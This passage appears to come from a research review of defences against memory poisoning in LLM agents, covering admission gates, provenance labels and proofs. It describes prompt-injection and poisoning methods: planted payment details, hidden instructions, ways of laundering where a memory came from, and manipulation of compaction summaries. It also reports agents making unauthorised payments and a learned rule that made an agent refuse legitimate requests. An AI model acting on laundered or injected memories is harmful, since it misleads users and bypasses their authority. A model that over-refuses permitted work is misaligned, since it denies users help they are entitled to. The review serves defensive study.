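admission recall = correct memories admitted ÷ all correct candidates

Admission recall is about good memories, whereas a scanner's recall is about bad texts.

Half of the candidate facts in each of the three benchmarks are wrong. MemContam has 2,000 facts about five short invented texts, such as a recipe and a biography. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 pairs of correct and wrong facts from long conversations, and MSC-Contam has 41 pairs from shorter ones. The counts in this table follow from the published rates.

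| Model used as the gate | LoCoMo-Contam, correct admitted (of 50) | LoCoMo-Contam, wrong admitted (of 50) | MSC-Contam, correct admitted (of 41) | MSC-Contam, wrong admitted (of 41) | MemContam, contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 15 | 38 | 22 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 | 7 | 38 | 14 | 3.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 | 11 | 39 | 26 | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 8 | 38 | 18 | 0.2% |

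With Qwen, the gate's contamination rate, meaning the share of admitted facts that were incorrect, was 34.1% on LoCoMo-Contam and 36.7% on MSC-Contam. The gate admitted 58% of the correct facts on LoCoMo-Contam and 93% on MSC-Contam. A baseline that saved everything had 50% contamination, and one that chose at random had between 47.7% and 49.3%. The random baseline was meant to admit 60% of facts, but it admitted 90% of the correct ones on LoCoMo-Contam, so its admission rate there did not match the gate's.

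MemContam is the easiest benchmark, partly because some of its wrong facts end with the words "which is incorrect". Zhang and Li treat its results as an upper bound. With Qwen, the gate raised the question-answering score from 0.474 to 0.840 on MemContam but hardly changed the scores on the two conversation benchmarks. Zhang and Li had already stored the correct facts in memory for those two, so the system could find them whatever the gate did.

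This set-up also made the gate's task easier, because on the conversation benchmarks it compared each candidate with an existing memory that already contained the correct fact. It still refused 16 to 24 of the 50 correct facts on LoCoMo-Contam, often because the evidence was indirect or scattered. A true fact that is new to the store would have less support, so the gate could refuse a larger share of true facts in practice.

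ConsistencyGate checks whether a memory matches its source, so it accepts a faithful note of a false source. A note that repeats the forum post's false claim of a five-year warranty should score close to 1. If the writer model wrote the true figure of two years instead, the gate would refuse it. Zhang and Li warn that users may mistake memories that pass the gate for verified facts. Comparing new memories with existing ones could also block the manufacturer's correct terms if the false note arrived first.

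*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that needs no model. Every word of a new value must appear in the cited passage, in the same order. In a test with 60 supported updates and 179 altered ones, the rule made no errors, while a gate based on a Qwen model admitted 72 of the altered updates. However, the altered updates contained added negations, reordered words or words missing from the source, which are the changes the rule detects. The rule would also reject many accurate paraphrases, and it would admit "five years" because the forum post contains those words. Cui and colleagues state that the rule does not guarantee that the source is true.

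### Contamination and lost memories

A gate's contamination rate depends partly on how many of the candidates are wrong. Let *w* be the share of candidates that are wrong, *a* the share of correct candidates that the gate admits, and *b* the share of wrong candidates that it admits. Then

contamination rate = w·b ÷ (w·b + (1 − w)·a)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate memories are wrong, and a gate admits 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The store receives 855 correct memories and 30 wrong ones, so its contamination rate is 30 ÷ 885, or 3.4%, compared with 10% without the gate. The gate also rejects 45 correct memories.

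With Qwen on LoCoMo-Contam, ConsistencyGate also admitted 30% of the wrong facts, but only 58% of the correct ones. At those rates, the same 1,000 candidates would give a contamination rate of 5.4% and a loss of 378 correct memories. Both cases would admit 30 wrong memories, so an operator needs to know the losses as well as the contamination rate. Refusing every write would prevent all contamination, and *MemPoison* (2026) uses this as a baseline to measure what is lost.

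In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested gates on errors that writer models had made on their own. Of 391 memories written from conversations, 313 had support in the earlier conversation and 78 did not. One unsupported memory recorded that a woman was already building a sports academy, when she had said she hoped to found one. Models judged whether most of the memories were supported, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of the labels.

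Across three models and three ways of checking, the gates admitted 84% to 97% of the supported memories but 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones. Gemma, with the most detailed check, admitted the fewest unsupported memories. At those rates, it would reduce contamination from 19.9% to 13.5% and lose 19 good memories. The most permissive combination of model and check would reduce contamination only to 18.7%.

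Liu and Zhao found that writer models often cite too little of their evidence. Nearly half of the memories lacked enough support in the passages they cited, but a search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of those. Showing the gate this wider history helped it keep valid memories. But with Gemma and Llama, it also made the gate admit more unsupported memories, perhaps because the extra passages made false combinations of facts seem plausible.

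More detailed checking can also cause the gate to reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao asked the gate to confirm four additional details, all of them true, the share of valid memories admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma, but only from 99.4% to 98.1% with Qwen.

*MemGuard* (2026) argues that admitting a harmful memory is worse than refusing a good one, because the harmful memory can influence later tasks. But losing a good memory can also cause failures. When Liu and Zhao gave models questions that depended on one memory, distorting that memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points. These figures do not distinguish an admission of ignorance from a confident false answer, which would usually do more harm. Losing a memory also does less harm if another document contains the same fact.

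An imperfect gate can still help a lot when false entries would otherwise outnumber true ones. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested a store of 50 items, of which only 10 were correct. A gate based on source reputation kept all 10 correct items and two to four incorrect ones, and accuracy rose from 13.3% to 100%. The test was tiny, and reputation was a good guide to truth in it. Sunil and colleagues found that a gate based on trust scores could block every entry when its threshold was too strict.

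### Holding a memory because of its origin

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested a gate based on the channel a memory came from. The gate lets outside information into the store but stops the agent from acting on it until the user confirms it.

1. The platform labels the user's statements as trusted. After the agent reads an outside document, the platform labels everything the model writes in that session as untrusted and records the document's identifier.
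2. The platform never merges trusted and untrusted entries, and a value from the user outranks any other. Untrusted entries expire after 20 sessions.
3. If the agent is about to move money or send data using an untrusted value, the platform shows the user the value and its source, and asks for confirmation.
4. A confirmed value becomes a trusted statement from the user and no longer expires.

Six models each played an office assistant for 60 sessions, in five versions of the workload. In each version, the user stated 20 details directly, and 15 legitimate details arrived only in outside documents. Another 30 items were planted, either false values, such as the wrong bank account for a supplier, or standing instructions to send material to an outside address. A simulated user approved every correct confirmation request and one in ten of the false ones.

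Motwani compared this gate with no defence and with labels that the model could see but the platform did not enforce. An attack counted as successful if a later action used the planted value or carried out the planted instruction.

| Model | Planted items saved, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, labels only | Attack success, enforced gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
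| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

A keyword filter on writes gave the same results as no defence for every model. Some models protected the store by declining to save suspicious items, but this also lost legitimate information. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved something from 6 of 108 planted documents, but saved just 3 of 8 legitimate bank accounts. GPT-6 Luna saved none of those accounts, although it saved something from 46 of the planted documents.

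Motwani removed the planted items and ran the workload again to measure how much the gate hindered the agent when there was no attack. *The Price of Safety* had also measured this for memory defences, but none of them had a confirmation step. The last three columns below show why the agent needed the user under the enforced gate.

| Model | Completed without the user, no defence | Labels only | Enforced gate | Platform asked for confirmation | Agent asked the user | Detail missing from memory |
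|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

The enforced gate interrupted the user on 14% of requests with every model. This figure comes from the design of the workload, in which 15 of the 105 requests were the first to need a particular outside fact. Each of those facts required one exchange with the user, and the system then remembered the answer. The number of interruptions therefore depends on how many new outside facts an agent needs, so an office that gains suppliers every day would have more interruptions.

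Unenforced labels led the agent to ask more questions with the cautious models. When the system merged the user's answer with an untrusted entry, the result became untrusted and eventually expired, so the agent asked again. With Gemini, 80 of the 155 exchanges were about information the user had already supplied.

The gate also depends on careful users. When the simulated user approved half of the false requests, attack success rose to 15.3% with Llama and 4.0% with GPT-6.1 Terra, but stayed at zero with Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku. Those three models never proposed an untrusted value for an action, so the user had nothing to approve. Llama almost always proposed the planted value, so only the user could stop the attack.

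The planted texts were simple and were not adapted to the gate, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real user might check a supplier's new account number against the fraudulent email it came from.

The gate covers only actions, so requests to prepare a draft needed no confirmation. With labels visible, Llama used an untrusted value in all 171 drafts where it had no better value. If the coffee-machine manufacturer does not count answering a customer as an action, its assistant could still quote the five-year warranty.

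### When the check fails or times out

A gate that depends on a language model or another service will sometimes get no answer. When that happens, a system that *fails closed* refuses the write, and one that *fails open* lets it through. Soft Instruction Control, for example, fails closed when its rewriter leaves the control instruction in place.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or denies an agent's tool calls. The service records each decision before sending it, and returns an error if it cannot. The agent's software then either blocks the call (fails closed), or lets it run and logs that no decision was available (fails open). Shaw crashed parts of the system during 17,810 calls, and no call that should have failed closed ran without a recorded approval. However, the product fails open by default, so an operator who wants it to fail closed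 has to select that setting.

Decisions can also arrive too late. The software waits two seconds for each one, and 3.6% took longer across Shaw's wider fault tests. The software does not resend a request that has timed out, because the service may already have recorded a decision. When it retries after other errors, it reuses the same identifier to avoid a second record. A memory gate needs a similar precaution, or a late approval followed by a retry could save the same note twice.

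A tool call usually has a user waiting for it, but a memory write can often be queued until the gate works again. *AGM* (2026), a memory system for robots, does this when its checking service fails. The failed query returns a special value meaning "no verdict", and the system pauses and retries later.

ConsistencyGate shows why a missing answer needs its own value. The published algorithm has no rule for when some of its five calls fail. Suppose two fail and the other three return a score of 1. If the system counts the failures as zeros, the average is 0.6 and it discards a fully supported memory. If it ignores them, the average is 1 and it saves the memory.

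Failing closed also gives attackers a way to keep good information out. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026), a design for checking data before publication, considers an attacker who causes failures on purpose. After a failure, the design calls for removing the partly written files, keeping a record of the failure, and having a process visible to operators read and check the data again. Without a similar remedy, an attacker who overloaded a memory gate could delay a correction to the warranty terms.

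### Refusing, quarantining and rolling back

An operator who doubts a memory can refuse it, quarantine it, or save it in a separate index that the system searches but can easily remove, as in WRITEBACK-RAG.

| | Refuse | Quarantine | Separate index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in answers | Never | After someone releases it | Immediately |
| If the memory is true | The store loses it, unless someone returns to the source | The store receives it late | Users benefit at once |
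| If the memory is false | It does no harm | It does harm only if a reviewer releases it | It does harm until someone notices and removes it |
| Main cost | Lost knowledge | Reviewers' time | Tracing and repair |

In the example with 1,000 candidates, the gate stops 45 good memories and 70 wrong ones. If the system quarantines them, a reviewer has 115 entries to check, which would take nearly four hours at two minutes each. A perfect reviewer would recover all 45 good memories and reduce contamination from 3.4% to 3.2%. The 30 wrong memories that the gate admitted would stay in the store, because nobody reviews them. If the reviewer also approved a tenth of the 70 wrong entries, contamination would rise to 3.9%.

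Removing wrong memories later requires a record of where they came from. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that had contained a planted item. None of the saved planted items remained when memories had origin labels, but 67% to 93% remained without them, because the agent's notes did not name their sources. Motwani did not measure how much legitimate memory the retractions removed, but the platform labelled whole sessions, so it would also have deleted good notes from the same sessions.

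Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of good memories during repair in *MemSecBench*. They poisoned the memories of 24 agent set-ups and then gave each agent a general request to repair its memory. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but kept all the necessary good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. Results varied widely even with the same memory system. A-MEM had a success rate of 93% in one set-up and 21% in another.

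Deleting a false memory does not correct the conclusions an agent has drawn from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method for cases where someone has already identified the false memory. The method deletes that memory, traces what depended on it, quarantines derived memories that have no other support, and reruns only the affected steps needed for the answer.

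On 150 test cases, the method corrected 85.3% of the answers, compared with 40.7% when the system cleared its whole memory. But 26.6% of the corrected answers went wrong again when the user's last request was repeated with the repaired store. Rerunning most of the steps lowered that figure to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case instead of about six. The method never quarantined a derived memory in these cases, so they did not test quarantining.

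Restoring a snapshot is simpler. Cui and colleagues save a list of all active memories before an update and restore it after a fault. This worked in all 272 runs of their hardest test. Undoing only the entry that the update was meant to change failed in all 136 runs where the fault had left other entries inconsistent. Restoring a snapshot also removes any good memories that the system saved after taking it, so Lin and colleagues distinguish restoring an old state from a repair that keeps later valid work. Neither approach can reverse what the agent has already done outside the store, such as paying an invoice or promising a customer a free repair.

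## Experiments on what happens when a model rewrites poisoned text

Motwani's gate used labels kept by the platform because a memory's text may no longer show where the memory came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often writer models remove signs of a memory's origin, and tested a defence that does not depend on those signs.

### Attack success and laundering rate

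Each test has two tasks. In Task A, an agent reads outside content, such as a web page or an email, and a writer model condenses it into a memory. In Task B, the agent retrieves that memory while doing something else, and may take an action the user never asked for, such as sending an email or making a payment. In one case, a web page mentioned a workflow for posting a review, to be resumed in future tasks. The writer model saved the workflow without recording that it came from a web page, and the agent later posted the review on a test server.

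Attack success here means the agent takes the unauthorised action in Task B. The laundering rate is the share of malicious cases in which the stored memory presents outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user confirmed. The table compares six writer models on 30 invented malicious cases and 96 built from AgentDojo.

| Writer model | Attack success, invented | Laundering, invented | Attack success, AgentDojo | Laundering, AgentDojo |
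|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.7% | 86.7% | 5.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 8.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.0% | 90.0% | 5.2% | 96.9% |

With Mistral-7B, 5 of the 96 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but 93 of the 96 memories were laundered. A test that counted only successful attacks would make this store look almost clean. When the agent kept the raw text, every attack succeeded, so rewriting removed details that many of the attacks needed. The laundered memories still looked as if they came from the user, and a later task or a more compliant agent might act on them.

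All six writer models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Their prompt included an instruction to write a helpful memory but none to keep track of sources.

### Laundering by newer models

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from widely used memory products. Each of 350 conversations contained a claim the user had never made or endorsed, such as a third party's report of where the user lives. A memory counted as upgraded if it implied more authority than the source had, for instance by recording the report as a fact the user had provided.

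The models upgraded claims, giving them more authority, in 48 of the 49 combinations. On average, they upgraded 17.8% of the claims, left out 74.0% and stored 8.2% with their proper standing, so about two in three of the claims they kept were upgraded. When the instructions required the models to keep the claim, the upgrade rate rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement reduced it to 9.9%.

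Memory products can also drop a speaker's doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave mem0 and LangMem ten tentative remarks that someone had become an administrator. Both rewrote all ten as facts, while a store that kept the original wording left them tentative.

Kwon then put different versions of the claim into an agent's prompt. The agent usually granted access when the claim was stated without hedging, whether or not the prompt named a source. When the claim included "probably", two of the five models never granted access, and the other three granted it for 24% to 40% of requests. Similarly, keeping the words "pretty sure" from the forum post about the coffee machines' five-year warranty may make an assistant more careful, but it would not help against an attacker who states the false figure confidently.

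### Filters that read the rewritten text

Xu and colleagues tested a content filter that blocks rewritten memories containing web addresses, words about payments, passwords or deletion, or some action names specific to the benchmark. With memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, the filter cut attack success from 93.3% to 20.0% on the invented cases, but also blocked 6 of 12 legitimate actions. On a second set, in which the attacks used indirect references or posed as preferences, attack success stayed at 93.3%. A filter for typical injection phrases changed nothing on either set.

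Another filter looked for signs in the memory that its content came from outside. Xu and colleagues tried it in four settings:

| Test set and writer | No defence | Origin filter after an ordinary rewrite | Origin filter after a rewrite that keeps origin cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases, Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 0% |
| Invented cases, Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
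| AgentDojo traces | 100% | 100% | 0% |

An ordinary rewrite removed the signs the filter needed, which made the filter useless. When the writer model kept the signs, the filter stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate action. But the signs help only if they trigger a check. On the invented cases, when the agent read memories containing the signs and no check was run, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-3B and 100% with Llama3-8B. Zhan and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models. Naming the source in the memory's text lowered the rate of unauthorised actions only from 50.3% to 40.5%, whereas a separate label specifying what the memory could authorise lowered it to 5.8%.

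Asking a model to guess the origin from the rewritten text did not work either. On the AgentDojo traces, a strict version of this check blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive version let 98.4% of the attacks through.

These tests show that a filter cannot recover a text's origin once the rewrite has removed it. Xu and colleagues never ran the content filter on the sources, so the tests do not compare the same filter before and after the rewrite.

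### The provenance-preserving firewall

Xu and colleagues propose the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which keeps each memory's origin outside its text. Each memory is a record with six fields: the content, its source, a trust level, a history of how it was transformed, risk labels, and a flag for material derived from outside. The writer model supplies only the content, and the platform fills in the fields that determine authority. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system.

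A rewritten claim has no more authority than the weakest source that supports it:

authority(claim) ≤ the lowest authority among its supporting sources

Suppose the user says to descale the coffee machine every two months, and a forum post says the warranty runs for five years. If the writer model merges both into one note, the descaling advice keeps the authority of user history, while the warranty claim is still treated as external. A claim can gain authority only through an event that the platform records, such as the user confirming that particular action.

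Read literally, the rule also allows a weak source to lower the trust given to a claim that a strong source supports. If a web page repeats something the user said and the note cites both, the claim counts as external. An attacker might be able to cause needless confirmation requests by repeating true facts.

Before an action, the firewall makes a deterministic check:

1. It classifies the action by risk, using the tool's definition.
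2. It finds the memories that support the action, using memory identifiers if the agent gives them. Otherwise it matches details such as an account number or web address.
3. If several memories match, it uses the lowest trust level among them. If the match is unclear, it considers every retrieved memory.
4. It compares that level with the minimum for the action. Searching needs only external support, opening a saved workflow needs user history, and sending, deleting, paying or changing a password needs confirmation by the user.

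In the main tests, no attack got past the firewall with any of the six writer models, and every confirmed legitimate action went ahead. When the store held 20 distracting memories and the search retrieved only 10 results, the share of legitimate actions completed fell to 79.4%, because the search sometimes missed the confirmed memory. Retrieving 20 results raised the share to 99.0%.

The firewall's zero result follows largely from how the test defines an attack. The test counts a risky action as an attack if the user has not confirmed it, and the firewall refuses all such actions. Xu and colleagues used 3,680 web pages, pairing each malicious page with an unconfirmed action and each harmless page with a confirmed one, so the firewall could separate the two groups perfectly without using the pages' content. The test checks that the software applies its rule, but does not measure how often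 real users would confirm a harmful request.

The comparison of legitimate actions is also uneven. On the AgentDojo cases with Qwen2.5-14B, the agent completed 1 of 24 legitimate actions without a defence and all 24 with the firewall. A gate can only block actions, so the improvement must come from the different memory records used with the firewall.

Above all, the result assumes that the platform's labels are correct. Xu and colleagues damaged some of them on purpose:

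| Damage to the labels | Attack success | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of source labels missing | 0% | 88.7% |
| 20% of source labels missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels lowered to read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

The firewall fails closed when a label is missing, but it accepts a false one, and its behaviour on legitimate actions would not reveal the problem. Its protection also depends on the attacker being unable to persuade the user to give a genuine confirmation. Like Motwani's gate, it does not protect answers, only actions.

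Zhan and colleagues tested a way to produce labels when the memory system has not recorded them. A model finds the message that best supports each memory, and the platform looks up who sent it. These labels matched reference labels for 98.7% of memories. Using them cut unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none, and the number of legitimate tasks completed went from 139 to 140. The method works only if the original messages are still available.

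### When the writer model produces the harmful record

A writer model can also put the harm into the record. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn industrial source material into compliance documents, such as hazard summaries, inspection reports and customs forms. They added instructions for the models to override the task, leave out information, falsify it, break the required format or leak confidential details. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The rate was 57.0% when the instruction was hidden in the source document and 73.2% when it was at the end of the prompt.

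Falsification attacks worked best, with success rates between 74% and 97% depending on the type of document. They succeeded every time against GPT-4o and 45% of the time against a Claude Sonnet model, which resisted at least 95% of attacks of every other kind. After a successful falsification, the finished document may contain a wrong value in the correct field but no instruction.

The scoring relied on phrase matching, so it may have counted some warnings as successful attacks. In one procurement document, Claude reported an embedded instruction to change a price to $0.01 and used the real price. An operator could treat such a warning as a reason to halt the write. Watson and colleagues did not test any defence or check whether the documents were accurate without an attack.

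#### Permissions after compaction

Some agents have a separate component that reads the user's latest message to decide which actions to permit. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to those permissions when a full context is compacted into a model-written summary. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message. Such a component would therefore treat the summary as the user's own words.

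In the clearest experiment, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and lists a different account number as plain data. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks to pay the rent. When one model derived permissions from the summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, compared with 59% for a newer model. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed that payment. An agent working under the summary's permissions completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

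When the newer summarising models kept an attacker's account from an injected instruction, they marked it as suspicious or not from the user in 219 of 220 summaries. They rarely did so when the attacker had written the account as ordinary data, in the same form as a genuine one. Fei and colleagues prove a general limit that underlies this result.

In their remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the permission component receives only the user's messages, which the system authenticates on arrival and copies word for word. If any message is missing, altered or out of order, the component permits nothing. In 40 attacked runs, seven attacks succeeded when permissions were derived from the summary, and none succeeded when they were derived from the user's messages while the agent still read the summary. The agent also completed 13 tasks instead of 9, or 19 when the system presented the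 summary as a tool's output.

Progent, the permission system in these experiments, normally derives its permissions once per session. Fei and colleagues changed it to derive them for every request, because the agent finished the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with fixed permissions, compared with 41 of 60 with updated ones. The failure therefore affects systems that update permissions for every request. The remedy also doesn't work if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives.

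#### False permissions without an attacker

In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found that writer models also invent permissions from harmless records. In one case, an approver allows a buyer to order only lunches. A routine purchasing record later lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer model then adds refreshments to the permission, and the agent orders them.

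Seven writer models created such false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests when they updated structured memory step by step. Once a false permission was in memory, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. With this kind of memory, agents carried out an average of 27.7% of unauthorised requests, compared with 0.8% when the writer model read the whole history at once. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three updates lowered the rate to 4.3% but required up to three times as much input. Timing also mattered in a single small test, where the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading records and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild.

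An instruction to record only permissions that an approver had granted lowered the average to 13.5%. But on the cybersecurity tasks, it raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4% and lowered legitimate ones from 88.4% to 78.7%.

Origin labels do not catch all of these errors, because a record may correctly name the approver who granted a permission but misstate the permission's limits.

#### A defence that learns too broad a rule

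In Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a model reviews an agent's actions and writes a security rule after each episode it judges harmful. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested SED with a message containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly identified the attack. It then sometimes wrote a rule against adding or inviting anyone, with no exception for the user's requests.

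In ten runs without this attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone. After one successful attack, it completed 18 of 50 and refused at least one in every run. It still completed all the unrelated tasks and blocked all 60 attempts at the original injection, so a test that counted only blocked attacks would have shown no fault in the new rule.

The attack works only if the agent obeys the first injection. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted that injection, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. But SED's judge flagged some legitimate actions as harmful, and these mistakes could produce overly strict rules even without an attacker.

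Noor and Jiang added a check between writing a rule and saving it. A model generates eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and the system tests whether the rule would block them or lacks a condition about who made the request. If the rule is too broad, the system sends it back for rewriting, at most twice, and checks that the new version still detects the attack. In a separate set of runs, this raised the completion rate for legitimate requests from 52% to 88%. Giving the rule-writing model a matched harmless example instead raised it to 82%. On a second agent model, the rate was 72% with the example and 60% with the check.

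The rewrite also removed some poison. Noor and Jiang tried to get an injected instruction into a saved rule, but the model wrote a general defensive rule instead of copying the text.

### Screening before or after the rewrite

The most direct comparison of the two positions concerns hostile language rather than false facts. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions in which the first agent was either hostile or neutral, and later agents relied partly on a running summary. A classifier scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1, and every summary scored below the 0.5 cut-off. However, agents that read summaries of hostile discussions wrote messages with an average score of 0.141, compared with 0.001 when the first agent was neutral.

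Without cleaning, the gap was 0.140. Controls applied to the summary left a gap of 0.086 or 0.103, depending on the method. Cleaning the messages before the model summarised them reduced the gap to 0.0006 or less.

Some of that improvement may have come from the preceding message, which agents could read along with the summary, since cleaning messages early removes hostile language from both. The result was also less clear with Llama-3.1-8B, where the gap was only 0.015 at the start. Cleaning the conversation lowered it to 0.005, cleaning the memory lowered it to 0.003, and doing both lowered it to 0.001. The difference between the first two results is well within the margin of error.

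Together, the experiments support screening the source for instructions and checking the finished record for the writer model's own mistakes. The second check works best when the checker can also see the source.

| Position | What a check can use | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source, before the rewrite | Original instructions, expressions of doubt, the channel | Mistakes the writer model makes afterwards |
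| Finished record alone | The exact values, permissions and rules that later sessions will use | The origin, lost doubt, and instructions that have become statements |
| Finished record beside its source | Added details, dropped doubt and widened permissions | False statements already in the source |

Comparing the note with the forum post could show that "pretty sure" was missing from the note, but not that the five-year figure is wrong. A second source can expose that kind of error. In Kwon's access test, adding a reliable staff directory stopped all three models from wrongly granting access, without making them refuse legitimate requests. Kwon did not test an outdated or poisoned directory.

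Running two checks also blocks more harmless notes. If one check wrongly blocks 2% of them and the other 3%, together they block nearly 5% when their mistakes are independent.

Compaction leaves less choice about where to screen for poisoned text. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that a memory manager selects what to store, so a filter can be placed at that step, whereas a summariser has to process the whole context. An operator can instead clean outside content as it enters the context, and keep the user's own messages and the origin labels where the summariser cannot rewrite them.

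## Proofs about origin labels and limits on damage

If its assumptions hold in the real system, a proof can cover every attack of a given kind, while an experiment covers only the attacks its designers tried. In 2026, researchers published proofs for three kinds of defence: labels that record a memory's origin, approval of a memory before an agent reads it, and voting over random samples of the store.

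### Three ways to hide an origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, defines a memory's *authority* as what the memory may cause an agent to do, focusing on consequential actions such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. A monitor, which is software outside the language model, sets the authority level when the agent saves the memory. External content gets "none", the agent's own notes get "inform", and statements from the user or a trusted tool get "act".

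An attacker can hide an untrusted origin in three ways:

- **Self-summary.** The agent rewrites a web page as its own note, and the link to the page disappears.
- **Echo through a trusted tool.** A trusted tool returns text that the attacker wrote. For example, a company's ticket system might return the wording of a customer's complaint.
- **Manufactured agreement.** The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

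Louck calls a defence *malleable* if some sequence of these steps can raise a memory's authority without real approval from the user or a trusted source.

### Why content and history are not enough

Louck calls a defence sound if it never lets untrusted memory cause a consequential action without proper approval. Louck's central claim is that no defence is sound if it bases its decisions on a memory's content, or on a derivation history that rewriting can alter.

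Suppose an employee types "Warranty: five years", and the writer model produces the same words from a forum post without keeping the link. Neither note has a recorded link to an outside source, so a defence that uses only content and recorded links has to treat them alike. If it lets the employee's note authorise a free repair, it also lets the note from the forum post do so.

This argument does not apply to a defence that refuses every action, which would be safe but useless, although Louck's theorem makes no exception for it. Louck tested a language model that scored memories for malice, and it stopped all hidden attacks only at a threshold that also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest tested threshold that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of the hidden attacks succeeded.

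Louck also tested two rules based on derivation history, which differ in how they handle unclear history. The table gives attack success, averaged over three models, for each way of hiding the origin.

| Rule | Self-summary | Tool echo | Manufactured agreement | Legitimate actions allowed when history is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow if history is unclear | 78% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse if history is unclear | 0% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
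| Louck's origin labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The echo worked against both history rules because the history correctly named a trusted tool. Louck accepts that a history scheme would work if its records followed the original source through every rewrite, but classes such a scheme as origin labelling. The theorem therefore rules out relying on certain information, but doesn't rule out every product that tracks history.

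The system must record a note's origin when the note is written, because if two notes are identical, nobody can tell by inspecting them later which came from the employee. When Louck removed write-time labels from a formal model of the memory system, a checking program found a sequence of steps that led to an unauthorised action. Zhan and colleagues' method finds the original message later, but it is consistent with this result because it relies on a record of the sender made when the message arrived.

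### When labels are sufficient

Louck proves that origin labels prevent unauthorised actions under three conditions:

1. The monitor labels each item correctly, using the authenticated channel it came through and never its wording.
2. Anything derived from several sources inherits the label of the least trusted one. A tool's output also becomes untrusted if any input to that call was untrusted.
3. An untrusted value can drive an action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or the user approves that exact action.

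Sources are independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and do not draw on the same upstream data. A company's own register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from one vendor would not. The user's approval is valid for one use and names the tool, the value and the amount, so changing the payee afterwards cancels it.

The proof takes each operation in turn and shows that it cannot turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Saving a memory fills an empty slot, so it cannot alter a memory that has already caused an action. Paraphrasing changes the text and the history, but the monitor's check uses neither. Raising a memory's authority requires the independent sources. The agent can act only if the monitor's check passes, and that check is the same condition that defines safety.

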